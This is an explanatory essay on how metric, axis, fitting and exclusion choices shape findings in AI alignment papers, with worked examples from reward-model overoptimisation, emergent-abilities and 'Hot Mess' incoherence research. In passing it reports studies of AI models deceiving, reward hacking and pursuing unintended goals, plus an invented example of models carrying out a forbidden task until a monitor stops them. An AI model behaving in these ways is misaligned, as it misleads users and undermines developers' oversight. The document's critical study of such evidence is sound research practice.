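# How plotting and curve-fitting choices shape conclusions in AI alignment papers

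## The plots, and the choices behind them

AI alignment research studies whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to train them to do so. Much of its evidence takes the form of two kinds of figure. A scaling plot shows a measured behaviour or score against model size, computing power, amount of data or release date. A tradeoff curve shows how much of one good, such as usefulness, a developer gives up for another, such as harmlessness, as some setting varies. Some of the choices researchers make in drawing either figure can change the conclusion.

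In an invented example of a scaling plot, a team tests four models with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Each model answers 200 prompts that leave room for a deceptive reply. The models give deceptive replies to 4, 10, 12 and 22 prompts respectively, or 2%, 5%, 6% and 11%. The team plots these rates against model size, draws a rising curve, and writes in the abstract that deception grows with scale.

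Suppose another team plots a tradeoff curve for three versions of a chatbot, each trained with a heavier penalty on harmful answers than the last. On scales from 0 to 100, the versions score 80 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, then 70 and 78, then 50 and 90. All three lie on the frontier, the set of points that no other point beats on both axes. A rival method produces a chatbot that scores 60 for helpfulness and 82 for harmlessness. None of the three older chatbots beats it on both scores, so it belongs on the frontier too. But if the team joins the older points with straight lines, the rival falls below the line, which passes through a harmlessness of 84 at a helpfulness of 60, even though nobody trained a chatbot with those scores.

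### From the runs to the abstract

Between the raw runs and the sentence in the abstract lie up to seven steps:

1. **Quantity.** The researchers decide what counts as deception and how to score it.
2. **Axes.** They choose the range and the scale. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 4, 16 and 64 sit evenly spaced.
3. **Runs.** They choose which models to include and how often to repeat each run. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a training or evaluation run, and runs that differ only in their seed show how much chance alone moves the result.
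4. **Smoothing.** They average noisy measurements over seeds or over neighbouring moments in training.
5. **Joining.** They connect the points, or leave them unconnected.
6. **Fitting.** They pick a functional form, meaning a type of equation, and compute the constants that bring it closest to the points.
7. **Extending.** They carry the curve past the last measurement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took most of these steps in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and documented them. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and which developers use to train chatbots. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones as imperfect proxies for it. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

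"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point, on the horizontal axis with a square-root scale. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The paper fits this method's results with R = d(α − βd), where R is the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to raise its reward, needed a different form, R = d(α − β log d).

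The team found these equations by experimenting with the curves they had. They also left out two very small reward models that performed near chance and lay off the trend, which they disclosed in a footnote. Both choices depended on the data. A later experiment supports the best-of-n equation. The team chose it using n no higher than 1,000 and only then ran n up to 60,000 to test its predictions, so they could not have adapted it to the new points. Their finding that larger trained models are no more prone to overoptimisation has much weaker support because they compared only two sizes, which they list as a limitation.

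### What a fit can and cannot settle

The most common functional form in scaling plots is the power law, y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, so the plot is a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of x multiplies y by 2^b.

The two standard ways to find a and b are least squares and maximum likelihood. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the curve. It gives b = 0.38 on the logarithms of the invented deception rates, so each doubling of size raises the rate by about 30%. Maximum likelihood finds the constants that make the observed data most probable. Here that means treating each of a model's 200 answers as independent, with probability p = a·x^b of being deceptive, and maximising the product of p^k·(1 − p)^(200 − k) over the four models, where k is the number of deceptive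 answers. This gives b = 0.36.

The two methods often agree this closely, but some data suit only one of them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on how much compute it takes to make text classifiers resist attack. The original researchers had tested their models only every few rounds of training, so the compute needed was known only as a range. Least squares needs a single value to measure the curve's error against, but maximum likelihood can use a range, and it gave an exponent of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78).

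A confidence interval is a range computed so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. For the invented 16-billion model, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 6% ± 1.96·√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200), or 2.7% to 9.3%. The 5% for the model a quarter its size is well within that range. For the exponent b, the 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.56. Where no convenient formula exists, researchers use the bootstrap, which means redrawing the data with replacement many times, refitting each time, and reporting the spread of the answers. Gringras (2026) did this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* for the reliability of a single safety score combining four benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, far too wide to support a decision about releasing a model.

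Such intervals take the researcher's other choices as given. The table extends the four invented measurements to a model of 1,024 billion parameters.

| Analysis | Predicted deception rate |
|---|---|
| Power law, least squares, all four models | 32% |
| Power law, maximum likelihood, all four models | 30% |
| Power law, least squares, smallest model left out | 23% |
| Straight line against the logarithm of size, all four models | 16% |

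The measurements are consistent with both the power law and the straight line. When fitted by least squares to all four models, both curves come within 1.4 percentage points of every measurement, which is within the ordinary chance error for 200 prompts. Deception rises with model size in every row, but not every row supports the claim that a model of that size would deceive on a third of such prompts.

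### Overstated findings and forking paths

That second claim would be an overstated finding, meaning one that weakens or reverses under an equally defensible choice of analysis. A choice is equally defensible if a competent researcher could have justified it for the same question before seeing the result. Without that limit, every finding would count as overstated, since a bad enough analysis can reverse any result. An overstated finding differs from a plain error, such as a bug in the plotting code, because an error has a correction that everyone accepts once someone points it out. It differs from fraud because nobody has invented or hidden anything, and every number in the figure may be right.

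The boundary can be hard to draw. In the same study, Gringras used a language model to judge whether answers were safe, and worked out how the results would have changed with a classifier that looks for refusal keywords. The switch would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. But keyword matching is cruder, so this is better evidence that scoring matters than that the original findings were overstated.

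How do honest researchers end up with overstated findings? The best-known answer comes from two statisticians, Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*. Their subject is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no real effect existed. They write T for a test, y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices, such as what to exclude and which variables to compare, and they describe four ways of working:

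- T(y): only one possible test exists, and the researcher runs it.
- T(y; φ): several tests are possible, and the researcher fixes the choice in advance.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs a single test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is what people usually mean by "fishing" or "p-hacking".

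Gelman and Loken think that many researchers run a single analysis but let the data influence which one, a procedure they write as T(y; φ(y)). When critics raise the problem, the researchers hear an accusation of fishing and answer truthfully that they ran only one analysis. But a p-value describes what would have happened across other possible data sets, so it is valid only if the researchers would have run the same analysis on each. In Gelman and Loken's invented example, a researcher expects political context to affect how well Democrats and Republicans do on a mathematics test. An effect only among men would fit the theory, as would an effect only among women or a difference in the effect between men and women. Whichever pattern appears in the data, the analysis that tests for it will seem like the obvious choice.

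Gelman and Loken defend criticising people for analyses they never ran. They concede that this might seem unfair, but argue that anyone who reports a p-value has already accepted reasoning of this kind. They add that the problem shrinks with large real differences, large samples and precise measurement, but can be severe without them. The published version, *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (Gelman and Loken, 2014), describes three psychologists who found a strong link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, the psychologists repeated the study with a new sample and a fixed plan. Based on the first estimate, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but the result was p = 0.59.

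Curve-fitting choices can depend on the data in the same way. In the deception example, the smallest model lies below the trend of the other three. A researcher might well decide that a model so small is too weak to deceive anyone, drop it, and fit one curve. If the point had fallen on the trend, the researcher would not have thought about dropping it. Something close to this happened in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how well models' internal signals separate tests from ordinary use. Its scaling plot covers 15 models from four families and leaves out the Qwen family because of "anomalous awareness patterns". The researchers gave reasons for the exclusion and put the Qwen results in an appendix, but they still excluded the family based on the pattern that the plot was meant to measure. A later study, *Representational Depth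 of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), found no simple power law within either Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2.

None of this implies bad faith. In a 2018 blog post, *People are missing the point on Wansink*, Gelman warned that talk of cheating smears honest people and lets researchers who know they are honest assume their statistics must be fine.

The number of paths can be very large. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on language models, an exercise statisticians call a specification curve. The experiment tested anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A reader also cannot easily work backwards from a result to the choices that produced it. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 project comparing the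 work of many independent teams of analysts, in which 95.2% of the variance in results remained unexplained.

### Why alignment figures are exposed

The general complaint is older than alignment research. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) traces similar complaints about AI research back to at least 1976. It lists four bad habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. One example of the second habit is a series of published gains that were credited to new network designs but came from better tuning. A design hardly modified since 1997 did best once it was tuned with equal care. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that the habits came from the field's fast growth, thin peer review and poor incentives, and they admitted to the same habits in their own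 papers. They also took seriously the reply that a field may make more progress with a fast, noisy literature than with a careful one.

Their list does not single out figures, but a year later *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) included "pretty plots" in a half-joking catalogue, along with never checking how far results depend on randomness. Statistical checks stayed uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

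One further problem in alignment work is that its plots contain few points. In Canale's survey of reported trends, most comparisons involve two to five model sizes from one family, and many stop at 70 billion parameters. With so few points, excluding one point or having one unlucky run can change the slope.

More runs would help, but they are expensive. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and the cost of training them by a factor of 3.5. Even at modest sizes, researchers comparing ways to train models from scratch seldom repeat a run with a new seed, according to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, shows what a single run can hide. The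 researchers trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the average scores differed by up to 7.7 percentage points. They had to drop five conclusions they had already written down. To confirm their largest effect, they would have needed about 11 seeds for each condition, which they could not afford.

Researchers' motives can also influence these choices. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, observes that most safety researchers care deeply about the danger they study and may read too much into signs of it. Committing to an analysis in advance would guard against that, but Gringras calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

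Finally, the systems that worry people most are often larger than any in the plot. *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of risks during training, extrapolates from the trend between a 4-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model to suggest that the risk would not be much lower in larger models, which were too expensive to test. The paper labels this a conjecture, and it may be right, but effects can change direction with size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports on a method that trains models to answer consistently. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the method reduced reward hacking (earning high scores in ways the designers did not intend) in 58% of runs. At 70 billion, it reduced reward hacking in none of the runs, and reward hacking rose. On another fault, emergent misalignment, the same method worked better in the larger model.

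An apparent effect of model size can also come from how a method was tuned. The technique in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) was effective in a 120-billion-parameter model, unreliable in a 30-billion one and mixed in a 550-billion one. The researchers had tuned its settings on the 120-billion model, so a plot of its success against size would partly reflect that choice. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) is more careful than most papers about size. It reports that its method's advantage widens with model size, but states that this trend is unverified beyond 8 billion parameters.

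## Choosing the quantity to plot

The vertical axis of a scaling plot usually shows a number that researchers have computed from the models' raw answers. Applying a different formula to the same answers can turn a sudden jump into a gentle slope, or a falling line into a rising one. The best-known dispute about this is whether language models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow, and much of it concerns scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. A more recent dispute is about a ratio that *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses to describe how AI systems fail. The ratio can rise even when both kinds of error it is calculated from fall.

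### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a scaling plot, the line for such an ability stays near the level of guessing and then climbs steeply, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the climb. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did far better. The claim mattered to safety researchers because dangerous abilities could appear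 in the same way as useful ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that researchers' choice of score had produced many of the jumps. Their argument starts from the fact that language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose a task needs a 30-token answer and the scorer accepts it only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^30.

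| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 30 | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

Raising per-token accuracy by five percentage points adds 17 points to the all-or-nothing score, and raising it by another four adds 53. The ability therefore appears suddenly in a plot of the last column, even though a plot of the middle column shows errors falling steadily.

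Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss per token, ℓ, follows a power law, ℓ = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so p = e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting k tokens right is e^(−kℓ). This chance is close to zero while kℓ is well above 1. It climbs around the model size at which ℓ has fallen to 1/k, even though the loss falls smoothly through that size. For longer answers, the climb comes at larger model sizes.

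A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. At a per-token accuracy of 0.80, the chance of a perfect 30-token answer is about 0.12%. On a test of 200 questions, this model has a 78% chance of scoring zero, in which case the plot will show it as having no ability. Getting ten perfect answers would take about 8,000 questions.

Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, the score stays at 0 as the model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.40 to 0.49, then changes to 1 when it reaches 0.51. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which the benchmark reports the probability that a model's underlying score on a task, Z, exceeds the threshold for success, τ. If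 Z is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, τ is 3, and the mean of Z rises by 1 with each larger model, from 0 to 4, the five models succeed on 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84% of attempts.

Measures of misbehaviour often contain a threshold too. In the previous section's invented deception study, the rate of deception rose from 2% in the smallest model to 11% in the largest. If that rate was the share of replies that the team's judge scored above a fixed cutoff for deceptiveness, and the scores followed a bell curve, this more than fivefold rise would correspond to an increase of 0.8 standard deviations in the average score. Both descriptions would be correct, but they would give readers quite different impressions of the trend.

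### Testing the explanation

Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching can make gradual improvement look like emergence. They examined six tasks with sudden jumps from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, and found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought exact matching didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

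Schaeffer and colleagues added tests, beginning with the arithmetic on which earlier papers had reported jumps. They collected GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they scored the answers for accuracy, performance jumped with model size on problems whose correct answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size. After they enlarged the test set, every model scored above chance even on accuracy, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as p^k predicts.

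Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench to look at many more tasks. They applied an existing "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical step from one model size to the next. At most five of 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. One of the original researchers had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and these appeared under only four metrics. Two of the four, exact string match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases, though that share depends partly on how many tasks use them. For a better-controlled check, Schaeffer and colleagues used the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice score, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities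 and the correct answer.

They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a cutoff they chose, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by requiring a network to classify several in a row correctly.

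The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular published jump. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities. They also raised the problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics for each and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (their total of about a million looks like a slip). With that many combinations, a few would show apparent jumps by chance.

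In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find the reanalysis less conclusive than its title suggests. They point out that some of the supposedly smooth curves are irregular, and that the plot showing smooth accuracy has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They also consider the cutoff for emergence too strict, because it required the best and worst results to differ by 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100, although most people would call the last step a jump. This objection is fair for the five metrics, but it does not apply to the hand-compiled list, which used no cutoff.

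They also object, less convincingly, that some tasks, including French-to-English translation, showed jumps even under scores that give partial credit. The translation task was scored with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues had found that BLEU drops sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, so partial credit alone does not make a metric smooth.

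### Jumps that survive a smoother score

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for real jumps. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved copies throughout training, and plotted each copy's performance on 12 benchmarks against its pre-training loss, the average loss on the text it learned from. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems), all three models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

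Du and colleagues also scored the two examinations with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The trends in both metrics changed at the same loss as the trend in accuracy. The Brier score had already been improving before that point, which they attributed to how it treats wrong options rather than to progress on the questions. Once loss fell below the threshold, performance improved gradually. This is evidence that improvement started suddenly, not that performance jumped, but anyone extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would still have failed to predict the improvement.

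Others have reported sharp changes in continuous measures too. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Gu and co-workers mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that the amount the models memorised changed suddenly as either model size or the share of biographies grew. These transitions appeared in the validation loss, which involves no threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in word length, vocabulary and other continuous statistics of a model's output, but these occurred during training, so they are weak evidence about changes between model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that some jumps depend on the random seed and persist under continuous metrics.

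*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a theoretical result as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It studies a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric cannot give a model that is one layer short the ability to solve the task. This refutes the view that every jump is an artefact, but Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some are.

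By contrast, Berti and colleagues report a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition with model size on any of 12 benchmarks. However, pooling thousands of models with different training data and methods would blur a jump that came at a different size in each model family. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps and leaves open which of the others reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. That seems right. Anyone who reports a jump should also show the results on a continuous metric.

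### When a near miss is worthless

Threshold metrics are still legitimate. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit does not reach the right person, and an attack on a computer network that needs 30 correct steps may fail completely at the 29th. In such cases the all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, and a rise from 4% to 74% is a real change in how useful or dangerous the model is. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on human preferences.

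The continuous metric is also useful for forecasting. For half of all 30-token answers to be fully correct, per-token accuracy must reach 0.5^(1/30), or about 0.977. A team that has seen per-token accuracy rise from 0.90 to 0.95 can tell that the threshold score is about to climb, which is much harder to predict from exact matches rising from 4% to 21%. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) turns this into a test. The test scores a benchmark both ways, fits the continuous curve using only the models below the jump, and compares the model size at which the fit predicts the threshold score will rise sharply with the size at which it does. A good match supports the metric explanation. If the continuous score also departs abruptly from its trend, something besides the choice of metric is contributing to the jump.

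The prediction can still fail, because errors are not independent. If a model gets 95% of its tokens right and its mistakes fall at random, 21% of its 30-token answers will be perfect. With the same per-token accuracy, 90% will be perfect if all the mistakes fall in one answer in ten, where half the tokens are wrong. Berti and colleagues mention a related finding by Elhady and co-workers, in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on the tasks that researchers cared about. Neither a continuous metric nor a threshold metric is therefore safe to plot alone, since the first can hide a difference that matters and the second can make one appear where none exists.

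### A ratio that rises while both errors fall

A ratio can mislead even without a threshold. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. The systems might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, which is the scenario behind much of the worry about misalignment, or they might be what the researchers call a "hot mess", acting in ways that serve no goal.

To tell these apart, they put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

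error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The paper's main quantity, incoherence, is variance divided by total error, with both summed over a set of questions. It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is random.

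The following invented figures show how this ratio behaves.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance ÷ total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 60% |

The larger model's consistent errors are smaller by a factor of 15 and its random errors by more than two thirds, yet its incoherence is more than twice as high. Incoherence can be written as 1/(1 + bias²/variance), so it depends only on the ratio of the two errors and rises whenever bias² shrinks by a larger factor than variance does. If both follow power laws in model size and bias² falls faster, incoherence approaches 100% as both errors approach zero.

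The study's measure for programming tasks, which computes error from the unit tests that a model's code fails, is an even starker case. For a single test that the code passes in a share p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is variance divided by error, so on one test it equals p, the pass rate. A model that passes the test in 3 of 30 runs has an incoherence of 10%, and a model that passes it in 27 has 90%. Over several tests, incoherence is the average pass rate, with the most weight on the tests that the code fails most often. It can therefore also fall as a model improves, if the remaining failures are on tests the model never passes.

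Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included MMLU, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, real software problems from SWE-Bench, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as a wish to survive. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function.

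Their most consistent result is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, on both GPQA and SWE-Bench. Accuracy hardly differed between the two groups, so variance's share of the error is unlikely to have risen only because the total error had shrunk.

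The results for model size are more mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, to separate easy questions from hard ones. Accuracy improved with size in every group, and fastest in the hardest. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest, though the researchers call this last trend "noisy". Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones, which is the pattern in the invented table. Results on GPQA were similar. Google's Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. In the networks that imitated an optimiser, bias fell much faster than variance.

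So the ratio can rise in two different situations, which a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell apart. On GPQA, when frontier models reasoned for longer, bias and variance both rose, but variance rose faster, so the models' behaviour did become more erratic. With increasing model size, bias and variance both generally fell, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias.

### The critics and the revision

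According to the paper's abstract, "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". The abstract then suggested a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected to both points. In most of the experiments on size, incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger. Larger Gemma 3 models, for example, were less incoherent than smaller ones on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and slightly more incoherent on the fifth.

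RobertM's deeper complaint was about the word "incoherent", which in ordinary English describes an agent too muddled to carry out a plan. Under the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes a mistake, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Neither result shows whether the model would pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also argued that the small networks in the optimiser experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. Similarly, a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to an exam question usually does so because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

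David Johnston offered a defence in the replies to the post. He argued that if future systems become very good at pursuing goals before their developers manage to give them the right ones, they should fail in a consistent way, because a competent agent with a wrong goal would keep pursuing that goal. Finding low bias and high variance in capable models would count against this picture. Johnston thought the present results were extremely weak evidence on the point, but that it was worth having a way to study it. He also pointed out that the post exaggerated in saying that coherence rose with size in "almost every experiment", and RobertM corrected it. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so an expert player could look like a hot mess.

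A different critic accepted the measure for the sake of argument and questioned the finding about reasoning length. Splitting attempts at the same question by length controls for the question's difficulty but not its kind. For many questions, a short, plausible chain of reasoning can justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify several. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. The critic did not dispute the correlation, but objected to reading it as a fact about the models when the experiment cannot rule out this alternative. An experiment in which the experimenters set the reasoning length would come closer to ruling it out. Hägele and colleagues did something similar and found the opposite of the correlation. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model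 except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget helps models correct their own errors.

One of the researchers replied to RobertM that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and agreed that parts of it were sloppy. Sohl-Dickstein also stressed that the measure describes only the share of error that comes from variance, not how total error changes as models become more capable.

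The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" in much of its text, and the abstract in the conference listing uses "error incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that bias and variance both drop as models grow, and they call the result about long tasks their most robust. They add that their method needs questions with well-defined answers, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals. The post originally called the results "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and it now calls them "a piece of evidence".

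The ratio is still the main quantity, and much of the argument rests on it. The paper still concludes that advanced systems performing complex tasks are likely to fail in inconsistent ways, without pursuing any stable goal. A figure caption in the blog post describes larger systems as "often more incoherent in their errors", under a heading that calls the relationship inconsistent. The result for size holds as a description of the make-up of errors on the hardest questions, though the paper reports that it is noisy. It is overstated if taken to mean that larger models behave more erratically, because variance itself, which is at least as defensible a quantity to plot, declines.

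### Plotting the parts beside the whole

Both disputes would have been shorter if the main figure had included a second panel. For a ratio, that panel should show the numerator and denominator separately, over the same models and in their own units. Readers can then see which of them moved the ratio. In the invented example, variance fell to 0.3 of its earlier value and total error fell to 0.125 of its earlier value, so incoherence rose by a factor of 0.3/0.125 = 2.4, from 25% to 60%. All of that rise came from the denominator. If variance had stayed at 0.10 while bias² fell from 0.30 to 0.07, the ratio would also have risen, to 59%, but the panel would show that random errors had not improved.

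The denominator also shows how much data the ratio is based on. If a model gives 5 harmful replies to 200 prompts and 3 of them are deceptive, 60% of its harmful replies are deceptive, and changing the deception label on one reply would move the figure to 40% or 80%. Better models make fewer errors, so the ratio tends to be most sensitive to single labels at the right-hand end of a scaling plot, where readers look for the trend.

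For a threshold metric, the second panel should show a continuous metric on the same answers, such as the probability of the correct option, the loss per token, or the judge's score before the cutoff. Researchers should report how many questions lie behind each point, since zero out of 8,000 is stronger evidence of a near-zero rate than zero out of 200. They should also redraw the curve with the cutoff slightly higher and slightly lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the prompts before claiming a jump. If the continuous curve is smooth, the team can use it to predict where the threshold score will climb, and test the prediction on the next model. If the continuous curve jumps at the same point as the threshold score, the case for a real change is much stronger. The figure should still include the threshold score when a decision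 depends on whole tasks, because a model that completes 74% of them may need safeguards that a model completing 4% does not.

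## Choosing the scale and range of the axes

After choosing a quantity to plot, a team has to choose a scale, which determines how far apart two values appear on the page. The scale doesn't change the numbers, but it changes the shape of the line, and readers judge growth largely by that shape.

### What a logarithmic axis does to a curve

Suppose a team gives models a forbidden task and counts how many steps each one completes before a monitor stops it. Models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute complete 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

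With two linear axes, the first three points fall in the left tenth of the figure and the fourth is at the far right. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the danger seems to be levelling off. Making only the vertical axis logarithmic makes the flattening more pronounced. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the points are evenly spaced and each rise is twice the one before, so the danger seems to accelerate. With both axes logarithmic, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.30.

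All four figures are accurate. The first tenfold increase in compute added 2 steps for 9 extra units, and the last added 8 steps for 900. The gain per unit of compute therefore fell, even though the gain per tenfold increase rose. The claim that "the risk accelerates with scale" is incomplete unless the writer says whether it refers to each added unit of compute or each tenfold increase.

Each common kind of growth is a straight line on one combination of axes:

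| Growth | Equation | Logarithmic axes needed for a straight line | Meaning of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + b·x | none | amount added per unit of x |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(bx) | vertical | rate of growth |
| Logarithmic | y = a + b·log x | horizontal | amount added each time x is multiplied |
| Power law | y = a·x^b | both | the exponent b |

A linear vertical axis is right when amounts matter, such as how many more users will receive a harmful answer. A logarithmic vertical axis is right for comparing growth rates because equal slopes on it mean equal rates of change, as Perceptual Edge's *Logarithmic Confusion* explains. A logarithmic horizontal axis suits inputs that span several orders of magnitude, as model sizes do. Log-log axes suit questions about ratios in both variables, such as by what factor doubling the compute changes the error rate.

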